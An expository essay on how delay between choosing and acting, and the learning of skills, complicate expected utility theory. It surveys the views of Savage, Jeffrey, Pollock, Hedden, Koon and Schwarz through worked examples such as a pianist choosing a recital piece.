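# Choosing now and acting later: how delay and the learning of skills complicate decision theory

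## What the standard model assumes about choosing and acting

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes of its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person, though economists apply the same theory to families, firms and states. The normative branch concerns how an agent's choices ought to fit with its own beliefs and values. The orthodox normative theory is expected utility theory, which Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Richard Jeffrey developed between the 1920s and the 1960s.

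The theory deals with the moment of choice. It ranks the alternatives, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one. But much of what people choose to do is weeks or years away, and some of it they cannot yet do. A student decides to become a surgeon long before she can operate. During the delay between choosing an action and beginning it, the agent may lose the chance to act, change its mind, forget, or become more skilled at it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much of this the theory has to represent and where in the theory it belongs.

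### The basic model

An option is one of the alternatives whose expected utilities an agent compares when choosing. Each option may lead to any of several outcomes. To each outcome the agent attaches a probability, on the supposition that it takes the option, and a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

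EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Here A is the option, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes O, which the agent must describe so that exactly one will occur. The rule is to choose an option that no alternative beats.

Theorists disagree about how to read "on the supposition that it takes the option". Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability of O given A. Causal decision theorists use the probability that O would come about if the agent were to do A. John Pollock (2002) points out in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* that the difficulties about performing what one has chosen arise on either reading, so the dispute can be set aside.

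The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain the usual way of measuring utilities. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. We set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, then ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If she answers three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, and once they are set, her preferences among gambles determine all the other utilities.

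### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The formula leaves open what sort of thing an option is. Two ways of representing options have shaped most later work.

The older one comes from the statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954. His example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states of the world (the egg is good, the egg is rotten), and each act has a consequence in each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for instance, yields a six-egg omelet if it is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Savage then defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to every state. Probabilities belong to the states alone, and the expected utility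 of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s.

Savage foresaw two complaints. First, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet of six. Savage replies that there are then four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Second, a spoiled omelet may force a further decision about breakfast. Savage replies that the list of acts was then too coarse, and that "break into bowl" should be replaced by several finer acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast in case of disaster. A chain of decisions becomes a single choice of plan, made now for every contingency, so acts and decisions are "timeless" in his theory.

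He called the principle "utterly ridiculous" when taken to its limit, because nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess by following it. He therefore proposed applying it to small, artificially limited problems, but admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting them.

Jeffrey's theory, which he put forward in 1965 and restates in *Decision*, does away with the division between acts and states and treats the decision-maker's choices as part of nature like everything else. An option is a proposition, such as "I bring red wine to the dinner", and to choose it is to decide to make it true. Its value is the expectation of utility conditional on its truth, E(u | A). The same measure applies to propositions that nobody controls, so one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one. The theory therefore needs a further condition to distinguish options from other propositions.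 Skyrms (1990), comparing the two frameworks, cites the usual condition, that an act-proposition must be "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", and adds that it takes causal judgment to tell which propositions meet it.

Savage's framework needs a similar filter. His theorem ranges over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including some that nobody could choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an "act" whose consequence is a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. So in both frameworks, someone has to decide what the agent is able to do before the mathematics can be applied.

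### Five idealisations

People who apply the model to ordinary actions usually take five things for granted. The simple use of the formula depends on all five, although they are not axioms and Savage and Jeffrey each noted exceptions.

The standard model assumes that an agent performs whatever action it chooses. Pollock calls this assumption action omnipotence, and his theory of rational choice starts by rejecting it. Suppose someone would enjoy a film more than an evening with a book, but can only reach the cinema by bus, and there is an even chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected utility of going to the film is an average over what may happen if they go, so the possible strike does not lower it. Yet anyone making the decision would want to take the strike into account.

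The standard model also assumes that the agent knows its options and that the list does not change. But a lost walker who plans to follow the map on his phone is wrong about what his options are if the battery is dead. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes the general problem. An agent believes that her options are A and B when they are in fact A and C, and both B and C have a higher expected utility than A. Telling her to do C seems unfair because she has no idea that she could, and telling her to do B is useless because she can't. The list can also grow, for example if the walker meets someone with a paper map.

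The standard model assumes that choice and act coincide in time. Pollock argues that they never do, because at any instant an agent is already either doing a thing or not doing it, and it is too late to decide. The delay may be seconds or years. For example, someone decides over breakfast to buy concert tickets after work, but the hall has sold out by six o'clock. Adding states, as Savage does, can handle this case, but only if the act is something like "go to the box office", because "buy tickets" has no consequence in a state where there are none to buy.

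The standard model assumes that the agent's beliefs and preferences stay the same until it acts. But a man who resolves on Sunday evening to run at six the next morning may much prefer to sleep when six comes, though he may have learned nothing new overnight. Jeffrey allows for such cases when he discusses mixed options, in which an agent picks between two courses according to whether some condition turns out true. He says that an agent who has chosen a mixed option should give the matching act a probability near 1 but not exactly 1, because the agent may be wrong about the condition, "bungle an attempt", or revise its decision.

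Finally, the standard model assumes that neither choosing an action nor practising it changes what the agent can do later. Savage's cook violates this assumption if he makes an omelet every morning, since by spring he will cleanly crack eggs that he would have botched in the autumn. Savage defines a consequence as anything that may happen to the person, which is broad enough to include improved skill. But the skill is valuable mainly for making later omelets, and a decision table that covers only today's breakfast leaves those out.

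The five assumptions can fail separately. A tennis player who serves the moment she decides to may still hit the net, so action omnipotence can fail even when delay is negligible. The sleepy runner is able to run, so a different assumption fails in that case. A theory that fixes one assumption may not fix the others.

### Choosing, intending, trying and succeeding

Delay separates several things that everyday talk treats as one. To choose is to settle on one of the options. To intend is to remain settled on it afterwards. To try is to set about the action when the time comes, which for anything complicated means, in Pollock's account, trying to execute a plan for it. To succeed is to complete the action. An agent follows through when it does, at the appointed time, what it earlier chose or intended to do.

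Each step can happen without the next. Pollock describes deciding to go to the grocery store in the afternoon, then being kept busy by one distraction after another until the afternoon is over. He never changed his mind, so he had made the choice and still intended to go, but he never tried. Someone who leans on a pry bar to move a boulder and fails has tried without succeeding. The attempt also leaves him with a sore back, which he would have even if the boulder had moved.

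Whether an attempt succeeds depends on what the agent is able to do, and "able" has at least two senses. Schwarz observes in *The Mystery of Agency* that a pianist with no piano around can still play the piano in the sense of general ability. In the sense of ability on an occasion, she can't, because a precondition for playing is missing. Schwarz thinks this second sense is the relevant one when people ask what someone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes the same distinction by comparing a trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball, to the same player miles from any court with neither.

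General abilities vary in the range of conditions in which they work. A player may be able to serve well only on a good court in still air, and a pianist may be able to play a certain piece only in her own front room. The encyclopedia also distinguishes doing something under control from merely doing it. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in the thin sense that she did so, but she didn't control the result.

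A skill is a learnable capacity that raises the probability that an attempt at an action succeeds. This definition deliberately leaves open whether skill is fundamentally a kind of knowledge, which philosophers dispute. Several philosophers cited in the encyclopedia hold that skills differ from other abilities in that they take practice to develop and maintain. Someone choosing under uncertainty needs to consider the probability of success. On a traditional analysis, someone has an ability if and only if she would perform the action if she tried. This gives only a yes or no answer, which does not help a musician who would get through a piece on one evening in five.

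### The pianist's choice

In January, a pianist has to choose a piece for a recital in June. She can already play the easy piece, which has a certain utility of 40 for her. The hard piece has a utility of 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Without practice, it has a 0.2 probability of success. Five months of practice would raise that to 0.7, but the effort and lost evenings would reduce her utility by 20. If she gives up halfway, she loses 10 and plays the easy piece, which leaves her with 30.

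By the method of the three holidays, a utility of 40 for the easy piece means that she would find it exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of triumph in the hard piece and a 0.6 chance of failure. An unpractised attempt offers her half that chance. Set out in Savage's way, with practice left aside for the moment, her problem looks like this:

| Option | An unpractised attempt would succeed (0.2) | An unpractised attempt would fail (0.8) | Expected utility |
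|---|---|---|---|
| Play the easy piece | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Attempt the hard piece without practice | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| "Play the hard piece well" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row is suspect, although its arithmetic is correct and a person might naturally describe her choice that way ("I'll play the hard piece, and play it well"). The row assigns the same good consequence to every state, including the one in which her fingers fail her. Like the wet stroll, it is a function that formally counts as an act but that she has no way of choosing.

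Jeffrey's formula also gives a value of 100, because the probability of success is 1 conditional on "she plays the hard piece well". Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* has a parallel case, in which someone finds a bush whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If "eat a blueberry" counts as an option, the calculation leaves out the risk of poison, and the option can rank highest even for someone who is nearly sure that the berries are tutsan. Schwarz concludes that the description contains information the chooser lacks, and the same is true of "play the hard piece well".

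In this example, relying on the figure of 100 happens to lead to a defensible choice, since practising to the end and then attempting the hard piece is worth 50 (0.7 × 100 − 20), ten more than the easy piece. But the figure ignores her chance of playing the hard piece well. If five months of practice had raised that chance only to 0.5, the practised attempt would be worth 30 and she ought to play the easy piece, yet "play the hard piece well" would still be valued at 100, as it would be if the recital were tomorrow.

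The false valuation also makes practising look pointless. If choosing the hard piece guaranteed success, five months of practice would only subtract 20 from the value of a result she already had. A pianist who reasoned this way would choose the hard piece in January, not practise, and in June make an attempt worth 20, half of what the easy piece would have given her.

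## The view that we choose only decisions or attempts

The bottom row of the pianist's table lists an action, "Play the hard piece well", that she could not guarantee. One response is to keep the expected utility formula but restrict the left-hand column to options that are more within her control, such as trying to play the piece or deciding to play it. The formula then counts the risk of failure among the outcomes, as it did in the row for an unpractised attempt.

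Decision analysts, who apply decision theory to practical problems, routinely replace actions with attempts. Pollock says that if a bus strike threatened his trip to the cinema, they would replace "go to the film" with something like "try to go", which moves the uncertainty from the action to its consequences. He finds the more general idea, that all choices are between attempts, in a passing remark by Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* also has a section headed "Probabilistic Acts; Trying".

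An example from Pollock shows why the rewording helps. Someone offers you ten dollars to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or a hundred to wiggle your right one, which you cannot move now and which may or may not recover by then. You have to choose now. If the options are the two wiggles, the right finger is the better choice however small its chance of recovery, because a hundred dollars is more than ten. If the options are attempts, trying to wiggle the right finger is worth 100 × p dollars, where p is the probability that it will move if you try, so it is the better choice only when p is above 0.1.

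But rewording works one case at a time, and someone has to notice which cases need it. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) points out that Jeffrey's framework does not itself represent how an agent identifies her options.

### Hedden's three requirements

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) proposes that an agent's options at a given time are all and only the decisions she can make at that time. The options must be mutually exclusive, so deciding only to go out is a different option from deciding to go out and post a letter.

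He gets there by asking what the word "ought" is for. Suppose you give a friend with a headache some pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers, and they are rat poison. In one sense you did what you ought to have done, given what you believed. Hedden wants this subjective "ought" to guide the agent, to settle when she deserves criticism, and to predict what she will do if she is rational. From these uses he derives three requirements on anything that counts as an option:

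- **Ability:** the agent is able to do it.
- **Belief:** she believes that she is able to do it.
- **Same mind:** it is an option for any other agent with the same beliefs and desires.

The argument for the ability requirement is that a proposition can have a high expected utility even when no one can bring it about. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but telling anyone to bring it about would be poor guidance.

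For the other two, Hedden uses a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording has the highest expected utility because she could then walk on without a detour. She is able to ford it, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek. She is in no position to know that she can, nobody would call her irrational for turning back, and nobody who knew her state of mind would predict that she would wade in. As with the cinema, the formula ignores the chance of failure, because the probability that Jane is swept away, given that she gets across, is zero.

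Jane also has a double, Twin Jane, with exactly the same beliefs and desires, who faces a creek of her own and lacks the strength to cross it. If fording is an option for Jane alone, then the two of them ought to do different things, although neither has any means of telling which of the two she is. Hence the same-mind requirement. (Philosophers put it by saying that options "supervene" on beliefs and desires.)

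Ordinary actions fail at least one requirement however we select them. Hedden's results for the possible rules are these:

| What counts as an option | Ability | Belief | Same mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the agent can in fact do | met | not met | not met |
| Anything she believes she can do | not met | met | met |
| Anything she knows she can do | met | met | not met |
| Any decision she can now make | met | met | met |

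If believing that you can do something is enough to make it an option, a hiker who is confident but wrong ought to do something impossible. Requiring knowledge avoids that result, but it again gives the twins different options. If both are confident that they can cross and only Jane is right, Jane knows that she can cross, while Twin Jane only thinks she knows it. Twin Jane cannot discover by reflection that her options differ from Jane's.

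Hedden attributes the rule in the top row to Jeffrey and to the philosopher David Lewis. A post on Schwarz's website, *What are our options? (again)*, disputes this reading of Lewis. Lewis took options to be the most detailed propositions that the agent can make true at will, and he required them to cover every possibility exactly once. In the post's example, Bob can press a button that is in fact a light switch, though he isn't sure that it is. He can therefore also make true the more detailed proposition that he presses a light switch. Every maximally detailed proposition he can make true implies that the button is a light switch, so none of them covers the possibility that it isn't. Lewis's definition rules out fording the creek as an option for Jane, but it also leaves agents in cases like hers and Bob's with no options.

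Decisions are supposed to avoid these problems because what a person can decide seems to depend only on her mind. Hedden illustrates this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do something if and only if you do not believe that you would fail to do it if you so decided. The toxin puzzle, in which a person can earn money merely by deciding to drink something unpleasant, lends this view some support. If Bratman is right, anyone with the same beliefs can make the same decisions, and an agent who knows what she believes knows which decisions she can make. Hedden thinks rival accounts would work equally well, as long as they also make the ability to decide depend only on the mind.

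Under this rule, Jane's calculation for the creek includes the danger of being swept away. Ignoring the upstream route, suppose crossing is worth 10 to her, turning back 0, and being swept away −100. If p is her probability of being swept away if she decides to ford, that decision is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, so she should decide to ford only if p is below about 0.09. If "fording the creek" were itself treated as an option, it would be worth 10 whatever the value of p.

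### Pollock's objections to deciding and trying

Pollock had considered and rejected both decisions and attempts ten years earlier. His main complaint about decisions is that they have consequences of their own. If he decided to run for Congress, his wife might be angry and he might feel guilty. If he ran, she might get excited, and he might see that it was the right thing to do. He argues that it seems wrong to assess running by the outcomes of deciding to run.

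Hedden has a case with the same structure and draws the opposite lesson. You would like to stay home from church tomorrow, and you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay away but forgives those who forget or oversleep. If "stay home" is an option, the formula weights the punishment by the probability that you would stay home because you decided to. If you are forgetful enough or sleep heavily enough, staying home comes out best. But you can't choose to oversleep by accident, and it makes no sense to decide on an action that looks good only if you assume you didn't decide on it.

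Hedden's view is stronger here, at least on the question of what to do now. Today, a person can only make a decision about next year's campaign or put it off. If running would change the wife's mind, the expected utility of deciding to run already includes her later excitement, weighted by the probability that the campaign happens. Pollock's example does show that whether to run and whether to decide today can have different answers. If deciding today would cause a quarrel but deciding next month would not, that is a reason to wait, not a reason against running.

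Pollock's other complaint concerns decisions that lapse, like the one to go to the grocery store. The likelihood of a lapse lowers the expected utility of deciding to go, but Pollock thinks it has no bearing on whether the shopper should go. Whether that is so depends on what else the shopper could decide. Suppose that going this afternoon is worth 10 and that he tends to follow through on such decisions four times in ten. Deciding to go is then worth 4, if a lapse has a utility of 0. That is better than doing nothing but worse than ordering a delivery worth 6, so a shopper who knows his habits would be sensible to order one. The remaining dispute is about whether he may treat his own distraction as something outside his control.

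Attempts raise a different difficulty, because we cannot always make them. Pollock imagines showing you a wooden block, throwing it into an incinerator, and asking you to paint it red. You can't paint it, and you can't even try, because nothing you could do would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone stops you from trying, so you still could not try if he had only pretended to burn it and you were fooled. If the block is gone but you think it is in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by flipping the switch that works them.

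Whether you can try an action depends on what you believe when the time comes to act, and you choose earlier than that. For Pollock, this delay is why a dependence on belief does not satisfy the same-mind requirement, though it might seem to. When the time comes, you may have no plan for painting the block or no paint, or you may not know which block in the pile it is. He calls an action infallibly performable if it is certain that you will be able to try it and that you will succeed if you do, and he concludes that no action qualifies.

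This is a strong objection to treating attempts as the options when the attempt lies in the future. It is a weaker objection to treating decisions as the options, because never making the attempt is one possible outcome of deciding. The burnt block isn't a problem for decisions either, since on Bratman's account someone who believes the block has burnt cannot decide to paint it, so painting it is not among the options compared. But Pollock also reports a doubt about whether deciding is always within our power. An addicted smoker may be unable to literally decide to stop, and may only say that he has decided. Pollock's own solution is to keep ordinary actions as the options and evaluate them by a different measure.

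### Koon's argument from doomed duplicates

Hedden's case for decisions rests on the claim that only they meet all three requirements. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced a kind of example that puts this in doubt. A hidden demon monitors your brain and will step in if you are about to make a certain decision. Even if you never come close to making it and the demon does nothing, the demon's presence seems to make that decision unavailable to you, though the demon is not part of your mind.

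Hedden replies that someone in this position lacks a capacity she needs to be subject to the demands of rationality, so there is nothing she ought to do. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, answers with a man who faces three possible decisions: to invest his savings wisely, to buy a dozen lottery tickets, or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would redirect his brain if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He has no inclination to choose it, and he buys the tickets. Surely he ought to have invested, and the presence of an angel he never knew about does not excuse him.

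According to Koon, Hedden narrowed his reply in 2015 to excuse an agent only if the demon would block the decision that looks best to her. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp that blocks the sensible investment. Choosing the woodchipper over the lottery tickets would still be a grave failure of rationality. So the man can still be criticized, and the decisions available to him depend on the imp.

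Koon's more general argument needs no demon watching the agent herself. It is enough that a duplicate of her could be in trouble:

1. For any agent at any time, there could be another agent in exactly the same mental state who ceases to exist immediately afterwards, struck by lightning or by a bus she didn't see.
2. That duplicate cannot take any of the options she seems to have, because even making a decision takes some time.
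3. By the ability requirement, the duplicate therefore has no options.
4. So any agent could have a mental duplicate with no options.
5. By the same-mind requirement, an agent has no options if a mental duplicate of hers could have none.
6. So no agent ever has any options.

The only exception is godlike beings who can act instantly. Since people plainly have options, we must drop one of the requirements. Koon drops the same-mind requirement and keeps the ability requirement, because without it we would be at fault for failing to do things we are unable to do, such as curing cancer.

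Hedden has written elsewhere that ideally rational agents would need no time to satisfy the requirements of rationality. As Koon says, this doesn't answer the argument, which concludes that human beings have no options. That is much worse than being imperfectly rational.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, had already developed a more promising defence. On his view, an agent's options depend on her own point of view, and in the ordinary case they are the decisions she is certain she can make. He accounts for ability by changing the rule of choice, so that the agent ought to do as much as she can of the best option. A duplicate with a microsecond to live therefore has the same options as anyone else in her state of mind, and the third step of Koon's argument fails. Because the duplicate can do nothing towards her best option, there is nothing she ought to do, and she is not at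 fault for failing to do the impossible.

This saves the internal conception of options, but the imp case is still a problem. If investing is the best option and the man cannot carry out any part of it, then on Mullen's rule there is nothing he ought to do, and it is hard to see what would count against the woodchipper.

If Koon is right, Hedden's view loses the support of the same-mind requirement, which was his main reason for counting only decisions as options. Koon concludes that bodily movements can be options too. In Koon's replacement theory, an option is a complete assignment of small movements to every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control, over a short interval. We may often know better which simple movements we can make than which decisions we can make. But the point about the creek doesn't depend on mental duplicates. Evaluating an option that guarantees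 success leaves out how bad failure would be, and "ford the creek" is not an option for Koon or Hedden.

### Schwarz's virtual options

Schwarz thinks the appeal to decisions is on the right track but that decisions, as we ordinarily describe them, are not suitable options. He sets out three conditions that options must meet. *Ability*, which is close to Hedden's requirement of the same name, is the condition that a proposition is an option only if some decision available to the agent would make it true. *Cover* requires that, for anything the agent can make true, there is an option whose choice would bring it about, so someone at a fork in the path needs an option for each branch. *Maximality* requires that no option entails another, so if you can raise your left hand or your right hand, raising a hand is not a further option.

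Jeffrey's example of a marksman shows how hard it is to satisfy Cover. An experienced marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and to the quirks of his rifle, thereby selecting one of thousands of configurations of his joints. The selection is voluntary, because his aims and information explain it, so Cover requires thousands of options. Deciding to hit the target doesn't distinguish between the configurations. We could instead count deciding to set his joints to exactly these torques as an option, but he doesn't know which torques he is choosing. If he had that option and were offered a prize for making that decision, he would be irrational not to win it, which is absurd.

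Schwarz adds that decisions do not provide the certainty people hope for. You might be unsure exactly what you have decided, or whether you have the willpower to decide it.

Schwarz takes more from the other idea in Jeffrey's book, probabilistic acts. On that model, choosing means assigning probabilities to several things one may end up doing. A robot that sends its motors the command to move left might thereby choose a gamble with a 0.8 probability of moving left and a 0.2 probability of staying put. Schwarz asks where these probabilities come from. They should change if the robot learns that the floor is slippery, and if a designer fixed them in advance, the robot would be too inflexible to learn when the command works.

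Schwarz's own proposal starts from the robot. Suppose the robot assigns probabilities to a tag, X*, for each motor command X. The tag describes nothing in the world. Choosing X* means becoming certain of X* and setting off X. The robot learns what tends to follow by observing the results. It might come to assign moving left a probability of 0.9 given X*, and a lower probability given X* and a wet floor. Schwarz suggests modelling all rational choice this way, with a tag for every internal state through which beliefs and desires control behaviour. These "virtual" propositions are the agent's options. There are enough of them for the marksman's case, none entails another, and being certain of a tag does not make an agent certain of any fact about the world.

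The model also brings learning into the theory of options, although it covers only part of how someone acquires a skill. A pianist learns by trial which hand movements tend to produce an even trill, much as the robot learns what its commands do. But her practice also raises the probability she is estimating, so the same choice succeeds more often in May than it did in February.

An obvious objection is that nobody deliberates over meaningless tags. Schwarz replies that ordinary descriptions are usually good enough. "Eat a berry from this bush" will do, because little depends on exactly how one picks the berry. When the agent could realistically fail, we can use "decide to eat a berry" instead. So in practice Schwarz keeps the analyst's habit of rewording options and explains why it works.

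Demons that prevent decisions are a harder problem for Schwarz. If a demon is poised to prevent a decision, the agent's mind still contains the corresponding tag, which violates Ability. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. In a footnote he raises a worse case, which has the same problem as the creek example, with a decision in place of the crossing. The agent merely suspects that a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left. This suspicion is surely a reason not to decide to turn left. But a demon that strikes first prevents the decision, so the probability of being struck, conditional on deciding to turn left, is zero.

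Mullen responds to this case by changing the agent's options. When she doubts that she can make a decision, he replaces it with the conditional proposition that if she were able to decide to turn left, she would. This proposition can be true even if the demon strikes, so the danger counts again. But such an option is no longer anything like an action, although the aim was to find something that an agent could be sure of doing.

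### What a long project looks like on this view

In January, then, the pianist can decide to practise through the spring and play the hard piece in June, decide on the easy piece, or leave the matter open. She does not choose the practice or the performance itself. She has to predict whatever follows her decision, including her own behaviour.

Let q be the probability that she practises to the end if she decides to learn the hard piece. The result is worth 50 to her if she does and 30 if she gives up halfway. The decision is therefore worth 50q + 30(1 − q), or 30 + 20q, which is more than the easy piece's 40 only if q is above 0.5. A pianist who puts q at 0.3 should decide on the easy piece, even though she is able to practise the hard one to the end and would be better off if she did. If she believes outright that she would give up, then on Bratman's account she cannot decide to practise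 it to the end.

Hedden accepts verdicts of this kind and applies the same reasoning to Professor Procrastinate, who turns down a worthwhile task because he expects never to finish it. Mullen also grants that if decisions are the options, an agent's predicted irrationality is always relevant and rationality demands less than one might have thought. Koon's small movements reach even less far into the future than a decision does, but Koon lets us extend them indefinitely when the agent is resolute enough and her surroundings are stable. For a pianist who meets these conditions, q is close to 1 and the difference hardly matters.

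A less resolute pianist faces a new decision each evening at the piano. Halfway through learning the harder piece, finishing is still worth 50 and stopping 30 by her January values. Suppose that by then she cares less about the recital and more about her evenings, and stops. Hedden holds that rationality applies to the decisions a person makes at a moment and never to a sequence of actions as such. On his view, she could have decided well both in January, given what she expected then, and in the spring, given what she wanted by then. Yet by her January values she ends up with 30, when she could have had 40 by choosing the easy piece at the start.

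## The view that actions should be valued as conditional policies

Hedden and Schwarz keep the expected utility formula but change the list of options. Pollock instead accepts ordinary actions as options, such as going to a film or playing the hard piece, and changes the value assigned to each.

Pollock's reason is that the delay between choosing and acting leaves the agent uncertain whether she will be able to try the action and whether she will succeed. Theorists who reserve probability 1 for necessary truths, as Skyrms does, must accept this uncertainty about every action, with or without a delay. Pollock wants a measure that allows for both kinds of failure and still applies directly to a choice between, say, a film and a book.

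### Building the measure

Pollock calls the ordinary expected utility of an action its "expected value", EV(A), and uses "expected utility" for a new quantity of his own, which we will call Pollock's measure. He arrives at it after considering three simpler proposals that fail.

The most obvious correction is to multiply the value of the action by the chance of success:

EV(A) × P(A | try A)

With an even chance of a bus strike, the formula halves the value of the film. It goes wrong when the attempt itself has a downside, as it does for the man with the pry bar. Suppose that moving the boulder is worth 100 to him, the effort subtracts 20 whether or not the boulder moves, and his chance of success is 0.3. The formula gives 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. But the full 20 is subtracted even when he fails, so the attempt is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10.

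The second proposal is to value an action by the expected value of trying to perform it, EV(try A). This gives the right answer in the boulder case and in the earlier choice between the two fingers. But it assumes that the agent will get as far as trying. Pollock imagines a war game in which one side is considering an attack with an aeroplane that the other side may destroy first. The more likely the aeroplane is to be destroyed before the attack, the less attractive the attack should be.

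The third proposal therefore multiplies by the chance of being able to try:

EV(try A) × P(can try A)

In Pollock's counterexample, you will get ten dollars whatever you do. Doing A brings another ten, and you are sure to succeed if you try, but there is only an even chance that you will be able to try. Doing B brings one extra dollar for certain. A is better, since an even chance of ten extra dollars is worth five. Yet the formula gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, because it leaves out the ten dollars you would still get if you could not try A.

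So Pollock discounts only the value that the attempt adds over doing none of the alternatives, which he calls "nil". A then scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 11 − 10 = 1.

A last correction concerns what nil is worth. Suppose you have no money except a one-in-a-million chance of winning a twenty-dollar bill, and consider the action of holding a twenty-dollar bill and rotating it through 360 degrees. This costs nothing and achieves nothing. But you can try it only if you have won, so EV(try A) is twenty dollars, while EV(nil) is a tiny fraction of a cent. The difference is almost twenty dollars, and all of it comes from having the bill. In the lottery, the tiny chance of being able to try makes the error negligible. With an even chance of winning, though, the pointless rotation would score 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 dollars. Pollock's remedy is to compare trying with doing nothing in the same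 circumstances, when you have the bill in either case:

Pollock's measure of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil | can try A)]

Rotating the bill now scores zero, because Pollock stipulates that an action's measure is zero if there is no chance of being able to try it. The agent should choose the action that scores highest.

Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, restates the measure for causal decision theory and also evaluates the attempt on the assumption that the agent can make it. The aeroplane example shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that earlier raids crippled the enemy's air force. The plane's chance of surviving and the attack's chance of succeeding are both 0.9 if they did and 0.3 if they didn't. On present information, the attack has a 0.6 chance of success. But if the plane survives until the time of the attack,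 the enemy is probably weak, and the chance rises to 0.75. That is the right figure to use because the attack will take place only if the plane survives.

### From actions to policies

Pollock admits that the formula looks ad hoc. He justifies it on the grounds that it ranks actions exactly as the ordinary formula ranks certain conditional policies. A conditional policy is a choice of the form "do A if P holds, and otherwise do none of the alternatives". The relevant policy is "try A if you can try A".

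Let c be the probability that the agent can try A. The policy leads to an attempt with probability c and to nil otherwise:

EV(try A if can try A) = c × EV(try A) + (1 − c) × EV(nil | cannot try A)

We can divide the value of doing nothing in the same way, as long as doing nothing does not itself affect whether the agent can try:

EV(nil) = c × EV(nil | can try A) + (1 − c) × EV(nil | cannot try A)

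Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the final terms and leaves c × [EV(try A) − EV(nil | can try A)], which is Pollock's measure. EV(nil) is the same for every alternative, so subtracting it cannot change their order. In the ten-dollar example, the policy of trying A if possible is worth 15 dollars and the policy of trying B is worth 11. Subtracting the guaranteed ten gives the scores of 5 and 1.

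For Pollock, then, choosing an action amounts to deciding to try it if one can. He accepts that one could describe his theory as the old formula applied to a new kind of option. But he cautions that most versions of decision theory derive the formula from axioms about preference, and someone would have to check that the axioms are still reasonable when the options are policies. He does not pursue this himself.

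Pollock's theory still differs from Hedden's over decisions that lapse. If a shopper gets to the store on only four afternoons in ten, Hedden's theory gives deciding to go a value of 4, less than the delivery's 6. Pollock's theory evaluates the policy of trying to go if he can, which makes no allowance for distraction. So if he is able to go all afternoon, going has its full value of 10 and beats the delivery. Pollock intended to take follow-through for granted, but the resulting advice is risky for a shopper who needs food tonight.

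### What doing nothing is worth

Pollock describes nil as a mere "computational device". That is true when the agent is certain to be able to try every alternative, because the same amount is then subtracted from each score. When the agent is more likely to be able to try some alternatives than others, the value of nil can determine the choice.

Suppose the film is worth 10, the book is worth 6, and an evening with neither is worth n. The filmgoer will hear on the radio before he leaves whether the buses are running, and if there is a strike, he can't even try to go. The film scores 0.5 × (10 − n) and the book scores 6 − n, so the film scores higher whenever n is above 2.

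Suppose he would otherwise play cards, which is worth 3. The film scores 3.5 and the book 3, so he should choose the film. If playing cards is listed as a third alternative, "none of the alternatives" means something duller, such as staring at the wall, which is worth 0. The film then scores 5, the book 6 and cards 3, so he should choose the book. It is hard to see why listing cards should reverse the order of the film and the book, since neither has changed and cards came last.

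The problem with the policy Pollock evaluates is its second half, which says to do none of the alternatives if the buses are on strike. A sensible person would read the book instead. Going to the film if possible and reading otherwise is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is better than settling on the book. In a footnote, Pollock mentions policies of the form "do A if P and B if not P" and says that he does not need them for his argument, but someone with a good fallback does need them.

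### What it takes to be able to try

The measure also relies on a distinction between failing in an attempt and being unable to make one. Some vagueness here does no harm. If staring at the wall and waiting at the bus stop are both worth 0, the film scores 5 whether we say that a strike prevents the attempt or makes it fail.

Pollock holds that someone who wrongly believes that a block has burnt cannot try to paint it, but on Schwarz's account of ability, she can paint it. Schwarz counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and she would decide to paint the block if she believed it was still there. He leaves open which variations are possible. For example, he asks whether someone with severe arachnophobia could want to touch the spider on the wall.

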